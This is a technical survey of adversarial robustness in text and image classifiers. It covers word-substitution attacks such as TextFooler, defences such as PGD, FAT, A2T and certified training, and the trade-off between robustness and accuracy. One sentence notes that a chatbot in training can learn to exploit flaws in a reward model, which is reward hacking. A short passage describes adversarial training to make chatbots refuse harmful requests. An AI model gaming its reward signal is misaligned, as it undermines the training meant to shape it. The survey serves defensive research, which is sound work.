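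Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, studied a more specialised problem, finding the names of biological entities and the relations between them in biomedical text. They report that adversarial training significantly improved PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical writing, but required considerable extra computation. To reduce this, they decide at random before each batch whether to attack it. Attacking each batch with a probability of one half saves about half of the extra computation.

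### How much of the gain survives strong pretraining

Models make fewer errors than they did in 2016, so it is fairer to compare methods by the share of errors each one removes. In the table, the method is adversarial training for the LSTM, PGD on embeddings for BERT, and FreeLB for RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Task | Model | Error without | Error with | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 7.39% | 6.21% | 16% |
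| IMDB | BERT, small version | 6.51% | 6.20% | 5% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 3.44% | 3.21% | 7% |
| SST-2 | ALBERT-xxlarge | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 17.9% | 16.8% | 6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT, small version | 14.73% | 13.41% | 9% |

For sentiment classification with tens of thousands of labels, perhaps a third of the original benefit remains, and better fine-tuning settings can account for much of that. The results of Sato and colleagues on RCV1 also suggest that adversarial training helps less when the baseline is stronger. They lacked the computing resources for large-scale pretraining, so their baseline error was 12.01% instead of 7.40%, and adversarial training removed 9% of the errors instead of 4%.

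On small labelled sets such as Rotten Tomatoes, RTE and CoLA, embedding perturbations have still added one to three points, and sometimes more, with pretrained transformers. They are worth trying on such sets, but so is random noise with a KL penalty, which takes less compute and may do as well.

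## Whether text classifiers become robust to changed words

Training a classifier on perturbed embeddings often makes it more accurate on ordinary text, but an attacker can change only the text, not the embeddings. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a regulariser. Later researchers still used embedding perturbations to defend against edits to the text. This gave almost no protection in some tests and nearly tripled accuracy under attack in others.

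### What an attacker can change

An attacker can edit characters, for example by misspelling words, adding spaces or using look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "a" in place of a Latin one. An attacker can also replace words, usually with synonyms, or insert content, such as an unrelated sentence or a user's search query pasted into an irrelevant web page to make it rank higher.

Most research has focused on synonym swaps. Bouri and Saoud explain in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) that spell checkers can often undo character edits and that paraphrasing a whole sentence tends to change its meaning. Synonym swaps usually keep the grammar and meaning.

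No single norm measures the size of these changes, so a threat model for text has to list the permitted replacement words and limit how many words may change. The number of possible texts is still very large. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) gives the count as $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions for a text of $N$ words with $M$ synonyms each. A 20-word snippet with ten synonyms per word has about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$, so attacks search only a small part of this space.

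### How a word-substitution attack works and how researchers score it

The usual test is TextFooler, an attack from 2019 that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements from a set of embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. It rejects a replacement if it is a different part of speech, or if a separate network that compares sentences rates the new text as too different from the original.

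Researchers report the accuracy under attack, the attack's success rate and the average number of queries it needed. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), BERT classified 91.5% of the SST-2 film-review sentences correctly before TextFooler's changes and 6.6% afterwards. The attack therefore succeeded on 93% of the sentences BERT had originally got right.

These robustness scores are fair only if the changed words leave the correct label the same. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" in a favourable review, a classifier that now answers "unfavourable" is right, but the experimenter counts it as fooled, so a better classifier can get a worse score.

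Yoo and Qi suspect that some attacks in their tests changed the meaning of the text. They compared two attacks, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that replaces them with any word a language model predicts will fit the context. On IMDB, the synonym attack fooled BERT more often than the stronger model RoBERTa (42.9% against 34.3%). The language-model attack fooled RoBERTa more often (81.5% against 76.6%), perhaps because RoBERTa was more sensitive to the changes in meaning.

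An attack's success rate also depends on how strictly it filters its replacement words. TextFooler fooled the same BERT classifier on 85.0% of reviews, twice as often as Yoo and Qi's synonym attack, which had stricter filters.

### Why an embedding ball can miss real words

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, with "good" at $(0,0)$, "fine" at $(3,0)$, "nice" at $(2,2)$ and "bad" at $(0,-2)$. A ball of radius 2.5 around "good" contains "bad", which is 2 away, but not the synonyms "fine" and "nice", which are 3 and about 2.8 away. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout this ball would treat "bad" as "good" and might still fail on "fine". Real embeddings can have the same problem, because pretraining often leaves "good" and "bad" close together.

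If the ball around "good" is small enough to exclude "bad", it contains no other word. The rest of its points are vectors that no typed text can produce, so robustness to them doesn't guarantee robustness to any real substitution.

The budgets that work well for regularisation are often this small. Miyato and colleagues used a budget of 5 for a whole IMDB review. A synonym half as far away as an unrelated word would be at a distance of 11.3, so this budget wouldn't cover even one such swap. Swapping 20 such synonyms would move the review by about 50.

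Training inside a small ball may still help against word swaps, because it makes the loss less steep around each text, and the loss may stay fairly flat for some distance beyond the ball. Only experiments with real words can show whether the training helps.

### Training on generated substitutions

The most direct remedy is to train on texts with substituted words. The main obstacle is speed, because some attacks need tens of thousands of forward passes to alter a single text. Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack and training procedure called A2T, short for Attacking to Training. Instead of deleting words one at a time, it measures the importance of word $i$ by the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient at its embedding $e_i$:

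$$I(x_i) = \big\|\nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_1.$$

A2T ranks every word in the text with one forward and one backward pass, and compares sentences with a smaller network. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

The network trains for one epoch on clean text and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, A2T attacks the training texts in random order until it has enough successful examples to enlarge the training set by 20%. The network then trains on the original and altered texts together. Generating more examples did not reliably make the network more robust.

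The table shows how often four attacks fooled BERT after ordinary training and after A2T. BAE takes its replacement words from a language model, and PSO from a different dictionary of related words.

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | Rotten Tomatoes, ordinary | Rotten Tomatoes, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
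| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On long IMDB reviews, A2T protected against all four attacks. On the short Rotten Tomatoes snippets, it hardly helped against TextFooler or BAE.

Old adversarial examples can give a misleading picture of a classifier's robustness. Yoo and Qi also collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB classifier and gave them to the A2T-trained one, which classified 94% of them correctly. But a new TextFooler attack on the A2T-trained classifier still succeeded 66% of the time, because its substitutions were fitted to the new weights.

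Reports conflict on how A2T affects clean accuracy. Yoo and Qi found that it raised accuracy slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on Rotten Tomatoes. Altinisik and colleagues later found small losses on both. Whether accuracy rises or falls probably depends on the training settings. When Yoo and Qi used a language model to generate the substitute words, clean accuracy fell on both datasets, as one would expect if some of the new texts no longer matched their labels.

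### Perturbing within the convex hull of synonyms

Two other methods, ASCC and DNE, keep the perturbation in embedding space but replace the ball with a region built from synonyms. If $v_0$ is the embedding of a word and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are those of its synonyms, the perturbed embedding may be any weighted average

$$\hat v = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{m} \alpha_k = 1.$$

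These averages form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the two-dimensional example, the hull is the triangle with corners at "good", "fine" and "nice", which excludes "bad". Because the weights $\alpha_k$ vary continuously, an attack can adjust them with gradients instead of searching through combinations of words.

Each permitted substitute word is a corner of a hull, so a classifier that gave the right answer throughout the hulls would withstand every combination of the listed synonyms. Most points in a hull still don't match any real word, but they lie between words of similar meaning.

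A defence that relies on a list of synonyms has a weakness, because the defender doesn't know where an attacker will get synonyms. Attackers can find them in a thesaurus, in a set of embeddings or with a language model. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which defences became much less effective when the attacker's synonyms differed from the defender's.

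A model may appear more robust than it is if its training data includes the attacker's replacement words. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind FreeLB) added examples made with TextFooler to the SST-2 training set in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025). With their variant of PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%. They suggest that the examples revealed the replacement words, which many attacks share, so even a test with a different attack can overstate robustness.

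### Embedding-space PGD with more training

PGD on embeddings needs no list of synonyms. In their 2021 benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and co-workers compared it with defences that use one. They left out the projection step, so the perturbation could grow with every gradient step. According to Yang and colleagues, PGD did better on BERT than many of the methods that were given the synonyms. Wang and Lin criticise the benchmark for covering only text classification, on two datasets.

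Yang and colleagues thought PGD training for text usually stopped too early. Clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs, but robustness takes longer to develop, and each epoch is slow. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), uses one gradient step per update so that the network can train for more epochs.

FAT also reuses the perturbation $\delta'$ that it found for the same text in the previous epoch. For a text with $n$ words and embeddings of $d$ numbers, it starts from

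$$\delta_0 = \frac{u \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \text{then takes the step} \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Here $u$ contains random numbers between 0 and 0.05, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\delta_0$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Each entry of the starting point therefore has a random size but the same sign as in the previous perturbation.

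Two measurements on IMDB support this design. In most cases, one-step and multi-step perturbations matched in sign in more than 90% of their entries. Unrelated perturbations would match in about half. Perturbations of the same text in successive epochs matched in 77–97% of their entries.

PGD with five attack steps takes six backward passes per text in each epoch, or 60 over ten epochs. FAT takes two per epoch, so it can run for 30 epochs with the same number of passes. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack on 800 test texts from each collection. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Yang and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training and PGD from an earlier paper.

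| Collection | Ordinary | PGD, 10 epochs | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of ordinary training on all three. On IMDB, FAT also reached 55.1% accuracy under an attack that takes replacement words from a language model, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary classifier.

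Most of the gain comes from longer training. When Yang and colleagues ran PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, it came close to FAT but took about three times as long. Reusing the previous perturbation raised accuracy on IMDB only from 67.3% to 70.8%.

The comparison lacks an ordinary classifier trained for 30 epochs. Long training can make a classifier extremely confident, and its probabilities may then barely change when TextFooler deletes a word, which gives the attack little information about which words to change. Results from GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose its substitutions, partly answer this objection. GBDA reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy on IMDB to 0.4% and the FAT classifier's to 46.8%. FAT gave little protection against an attack that also rephrases sentences, keeping only 8.8% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary classifier.

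Yang and colleagues also compared FAT with ASCC, using ASCC's original synonyms and settings. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was as follows.

| Training time | ASCC | FAT |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| About 7 hours | 18.3% | 64.9% |
| About 10 hours | 51.9% | 74.4% |

FAT learned faster, but ASCC gained more than 33 points in the last three hours and might have kept improving with more training. The table is therefore better evidence of which method learns faster than of which is more robust in the end.

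### Why another benchmark found little benefit

Wang and Lin tested PGD on embeddings with six datasets, using whole test sets instead of samples, and found much weaker protection. With BERT, accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 6.6% to 8.7% on SST-2, from 3.9% to 12.9% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 2.3% to 9.9% on the paraphrase task MRPC. With DeBERTa, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 9.9% to 5.4%. FreeLB was no better overall.

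They trained for only four epochs and chose the learning rate by clean accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference. FAT itself gave far less protection after 10 epochs than after 30. The A2T results suggest that short texts may also be harder to defend, but length can't be the whole explanation, because FAT gained 43 points on QNLI's short questions and sentences.

During training, the best defence in this benchmark divided the logits by a number called the temperature, set to about 10 and adjusted for how uncertain each prediction was. It used no adversarial examples, and it raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack to 43.3%. Training RoBERTa this way took 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD took 6.3 times as long.

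This result needs a further check, because temperature training could make a classifier overconfident. Raina and co-workers, who proposed the method in 2024, had warned that overconfident classifiers can seem robust when they are not, because their probabilities hardly move when a word is changed. Temperature training divides the logits during training, but a network can cancel the division by learning logits ten times as large, and its probabilities become extreme once the division is removed. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with its default settings. The evidence for the defence would be much stronger if an attack on rescaled logits gave similar results.

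### Larger steps and the loss of clean accuracy

Earlier work on text had mostly used small perturbations, which often improved clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested larger ones by raising the PGD step size from 0.01 to 0.07 when fine-tuning BERT on SST-2. As the steps grew, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD but produced less robust models.

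They explain this by approximating the loss after $k$ steps. If each step is $\delta_t = \alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at that point, the step raises the loss by about $\delta_t \cdot g_t = \alpha\|g_t\|_2^2$. Adding up the steps gives

$$L(\theta, s+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, s, y) + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|g_t\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the clean loss, and the second penalises a steep loss around the text. Larger steps give the penalty more weight, which makes the network more stable but makes it fit the clean texts less closely. FreeLB averages the loss over all $k$ perturbed versions, and a late step affects only the last few of them. Its penalty therefore has a total weight of $(k+1)/2$, compared with $k$ for PGD. With five steps, the weight is 3 for FreeLB and 5 for PGD.

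Training with PGD at a step size of 0.04 lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.3% to 89.1% and raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 8.1% to 13.0%. On AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts prepared in advance, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.1%. Gaining five points under TextFooler is worth losing three on ordinary sentences only if attacks are common.

When Zhu and colleagues kept the product of step size and number of steps at 0.4, five or six steps gave the best robustness. They suspect that more steps cause robust overfitting.

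Yang and colleagues saw almost no loss of clean accuracy with $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.4, but clean and robust accuracy both fell as they raised it to 1.0, most clearly on QNLI. Text length may explain part of the disagreement, because both groups measure the perturbation over the whole text. If a perturbation of fixed size is spread evenly, it moves each word about four times as far in a 17-word SST-2 sentence as in a 268-word IMDB review. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, PGD lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDB, but by 3.2 on SST-2 and 3.6 on QNLI, whose texts are also short.

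### Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of edit

A defender rarely knows which kind of edit to expect. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin studied how well training against one kind of edit protects against another. They used models that score texts instead of labelling them: retrievers and rerankers, which score how well a passage matches a search query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

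An attack that edits words succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. This criterion avoids much of the dispute over whether an edit has changed the label. An attack that inserts a sentence of random text succeeds if it raises the score of a good passage or answer at all, since random text should never improve either.

Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, so most editing attacks eventually succeeded. The average number of edits is therefore more informative than the success rate. The table shows the results for rerankers, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words, while HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. PGD here takes a single step on the embeddings.

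| Training | Simple edits needed | HotFlip swaps needed | Inserted sentence succeeds | Inserted query succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

PGD and both kinds of edit training made the reranker harder to fool with edits but left it about as vulnerable to inserted sentences as before. Training on inserted content almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. In reward models, however, training on inserted content also protected against edits, and did so better than PGD.

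Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, and the combined reranker also ranked ordinary passages slightly better than the original. The added robustness is useful in reward models because a chatbot in training can learn to exploit their flaws, much as an attacker would. When Tamber and colleagues trained a Llama model with the combined reward model, another language model chose its answers in 46.3% of comparisons, compared with 42.6% for a Llama model trained with the ordinary reward model.

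Spammers can easily switch from one kind of edit to another to evade a filter. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (September 2026) trained BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it with edited spam added to the training set. One version's training set included every kind of edit they tested, while a second version's included only inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of altered spam that each version detected, for four kinds of edit missing from the second version's training set.

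| Edit | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted character | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Look-alike foreign letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of edits but not between families. The evidence for transfer within a family is limited, because ordinary BERT already detected at least 94% of the spam with visible edits, which left little room for improvement. On look-alike letters, a harder test, training on two other kinds of edit achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement but left a gap of 19.8 points. This gap matters in practice because messages with look-alike letters survived real delivery to both Android phones and iPhones.

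The detection rates probably also overstate the protection, because Salman and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on altered messages they had generated earlier. The A2T experiment shows that a classifier can handle nearly all the old examples and still fail against a fresh attack.

### Certified training and purification

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a stronger search will fail, but certified methods can for a fixed list of synonyms. One such method, interval bound propagation, encloses a word's synonyms in a box and computes upper and lower limits on the scores the network could give anywhere in it. In the earlier example, the box around "good", "fine" and "nice" has twice the area of the triangle they form. The limits must also hold in the space outside the triangle, so they tend to be too cautious.

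Bouri and Saoud instead limit how fast the network's outputs can change. If $M_{ij}$ is the largest slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes that output by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. For two inputs with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 that change by 1 and 2, the limit is 0.9. If the same limit holds for every label, the predicted label can't change as long as the correct one leads by more than 1.8. Training penalises large slopes. On IMDB, they report a certified robust accuracy of 84.3%, about 16.7% above interval bound propagation.

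In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (June 2026) added a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. They report 90.7% certified robust accuracy on a dataset from Yahoo, about 23.4% above the result with the slope penalty alone. The curvature term can't tighten the guarantee itself, because $M_{ij}$ already limits the slope everywhere and the new formula only adds to that limit, so the improvement must come from the smoother network that the penalty produces.

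These results cover LSTMs, convolutional networks and a newer sequence model called S4, not the large transformers used in most of the experiments above. The guarantee also applies only to replacements on the synonym list, so a certified classifier may fail on a replacement from another thesaurus. Bouri and Saoud acknowledge that real attackers aren't limited to the list.

Purification changes the input instead of the classifier's training. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, train a model of where the embeddings of clean sentences lie. When a sentence's embedding falls outside that region, their system moves it back by the shortest path before classifying the sentence. They report the best robustness so far on three datasets, with clean accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. If this holds up,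 purification avoids the loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues found. But PixelDefend, which purified images, failed against an attack designed for it, so purification for text needs similar tests.

### Large language models

Adversarial training can also make chatbots refuse harmful requests more reliably. One approach trains the model on adversarial prompts made of real tokens, but finding them is slow, and the model may learn to resist only the search method that produced them. In 2024, Xhonneux and co-workers adapted PGD-style training to chatbots by perturbing the embeddings of harmful requests and training the model to refuse them anyway. According to Tamber and colleagues, this kind of training often improves robustness to several families of attack but makes the model less useful for ordinary tasks. MixAT, from 2025, combines the embedding perturbations with paraphrased requests,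 so the training also covers changes in wording. The two kinds of training complement each other, but combining them also often reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

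## How large the loss of clean accuracy is, and why it occurs

In text classification, adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy, depending largely on the size of the perturbations. When it is used to defend image networks, it almost always lowers clean accuracy.

### The size of the loss

Papers on robust image networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that the same design reaches with ordinary training. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared the two clean accuracies for 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench. The table covers the 90 whose exact design has a published accuracy with ordinary training, and gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

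| Images and budget | Networks matched | Average loss | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 41 of 98 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 9 of 20 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 of 38 | 14.0 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 of 30 | 8.5 | gain of 0.4 | 20.5 |

With ordinary training, a typical network in the first row misclassifies about 4% of CIFAR-10 images, so losing 7.9 points of accuracy roughly triples its errors. The gaps are larger when measured against the best ordinarily trained network of any design (12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 29.5 on CIFAR-100), but those gaps also include the advantage of better designs.

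These averages are rougher than they look. Niklas Bunzel, who compiled the benchmark, collected the ordinary networks' accuracies by hand from papers and public code, each with its own training recipe. For 94 robust networks he found no ordinary network of exactly the same design, so he used a similar one. Including these raises the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 to 17.5 points. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks also had extra training data, which probably makes their losses look smaller. Some figure captions give ranges that contradict the tables, and the tables are the safer source.

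*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment that trained one CIFAR-10 network design with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with PGD training at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. When half of each batch was clean images, the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255 shrank from 12.6 to 7.5 points, but robust accuracy also fell, from 41.9% to 37.6%. Mądry and colleagues had found losses of similar size.

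On the leaderboard as a whole, though, robustness and clean accuracy have risen together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98. Those ten lead mostly because of more data, larger networks and better training. The trade-off appears when the network and the training set stay the same and only the training objective changes.

### A problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable

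Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss may be unavoidable, however much data the defender has. Their argument uses an artificial problem with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

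With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p = 0.95$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This moves the mean of their average to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

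| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No classifier can combine the best of both rows. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier of any kind has clean error $\delta$, its robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

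The proof relies on the attack giving the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the other label. Suppose the label is $+1$, the strong feature is correct, and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The input then has the same distribution as a clean input whose label is $-1$ and whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs $-1$ for such inputs is right on the clean ones but wrong on the attacked ones.

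Let $u$ be the error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct, and $v$ the error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error } \delta = pu + (1-p)v, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = pv + (1-p)u.$$

Multiplying $\delta$ by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pv + \frac{p^2}{1-p}u$. Since $p$ is at least one half, $\frac{p^2}{1-p}$ is at least $1-p$, so the accuracy under attack cannot exceed this product. A better attack could only lower this accuracy.

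Adversarial training selects the strong feature, in the second row of the table. For a linear classifier, each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the margin by 0.03 on average but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06, so training removes the weight. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the clean error and the further error that the attack adds. In this example, the average of the weak features has a clean error of 0.13% and an added error of 99.74%, while the strong feature has a clean error of 5% and no added error. Minimising the robust error therefore raises the clean error by nearly five percentage points.

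The trade-off depends on how much the attacker can change each feature. If the limit is 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack. That is more often than the strong feature, so discarding the weak features during robust training would not improve accuracy under attack.

### Useful signals that people cannot see

Experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain anything like these weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number. With two labels, $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robust.

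In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. A picture that a person would still plainly see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
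|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. In the last row, every training image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have got nearly every test image wrong. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than four times the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

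Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a PGD-trained network. For each original image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in that network's last hidden layer as the original did. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network instead of the PGD-trained one, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

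A small part of the 63.3%, however, may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature at all, because another researcher had constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are and proposes measuring their usefulness across several kinds of learning, not just supervised classification.

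Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found weak signals in CIFAR-10 without using a network to define them. They used principal component analysis, which expresses each image as a sum of 3,072 fixed patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 patterns leaves only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The network reached 39% when trained on only the last 1,024 patterns, which hold 0.02% of the variation, and 43% when trained on only the first 16, which hold 72%.

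These experiments show that small signals can be enough to classify many images. Larger features may carry the same information, so a network may not need the small signals to reach 95% accuracy. It is therefore plausible but unproven that PGD training lowers clean accuracy by discarding the small signals.

### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off is not inherent to image classification. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label.

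| Images | Budget | Twice the budget | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, images from different classes were always more than twice the perturbation budget apart. On MNIST this is also true at the more usual budget of 0.3.

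If whole classes are separated in this way, a perfect classifier exists, which gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest image. An attack within the budget $\epsilon$ leaves an image at most $\epsilon$ from its own class. Every other class was more than $2\epsilon$ away, so it is still more than $\epsilon$ away, and the label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. They point out that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues uses classes that overlap and a budget at least as large as the distance between the means of each weak feature.

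However, building this perfect classifier requires knowing every possible image of every class, and a finite sample can be misleading about whether classes overlap. Among 50,000 points drawn from the artificial problem above, even the closest two with different labels will almost certainly be more than 4 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The classes would look extremely well separated by the test in the table, although no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this problem. The distances are so large because $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any one feature, and two random points with 10,000 features, like two unrelated photographs, nearly always differ a lot in at least one.

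Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full distribution of images. They argue that nearly identical images of different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But even a real gap between the classes would not show whether a network can find the right boundary from 50,000 examples.

A more familiar argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people are both when they classify images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle features that networks use. A human study on CIFAR-10 by Bartoldson and colleagues supports this reply, since participants misclassified more than a tenth of the clean images they were shown. Human vision is evidence that a robust classifier can reach about 90% accuracy on these small images, compared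 with roughly 95% for ordinary networks.

### Too little data

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may require far more examples than learning an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ for label $+1$ and at $-\theta$ for label $-1$. When the clouds have a suitable width, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but every learning method needs at least about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples for robust accuracy, up to a logarithmic factor.

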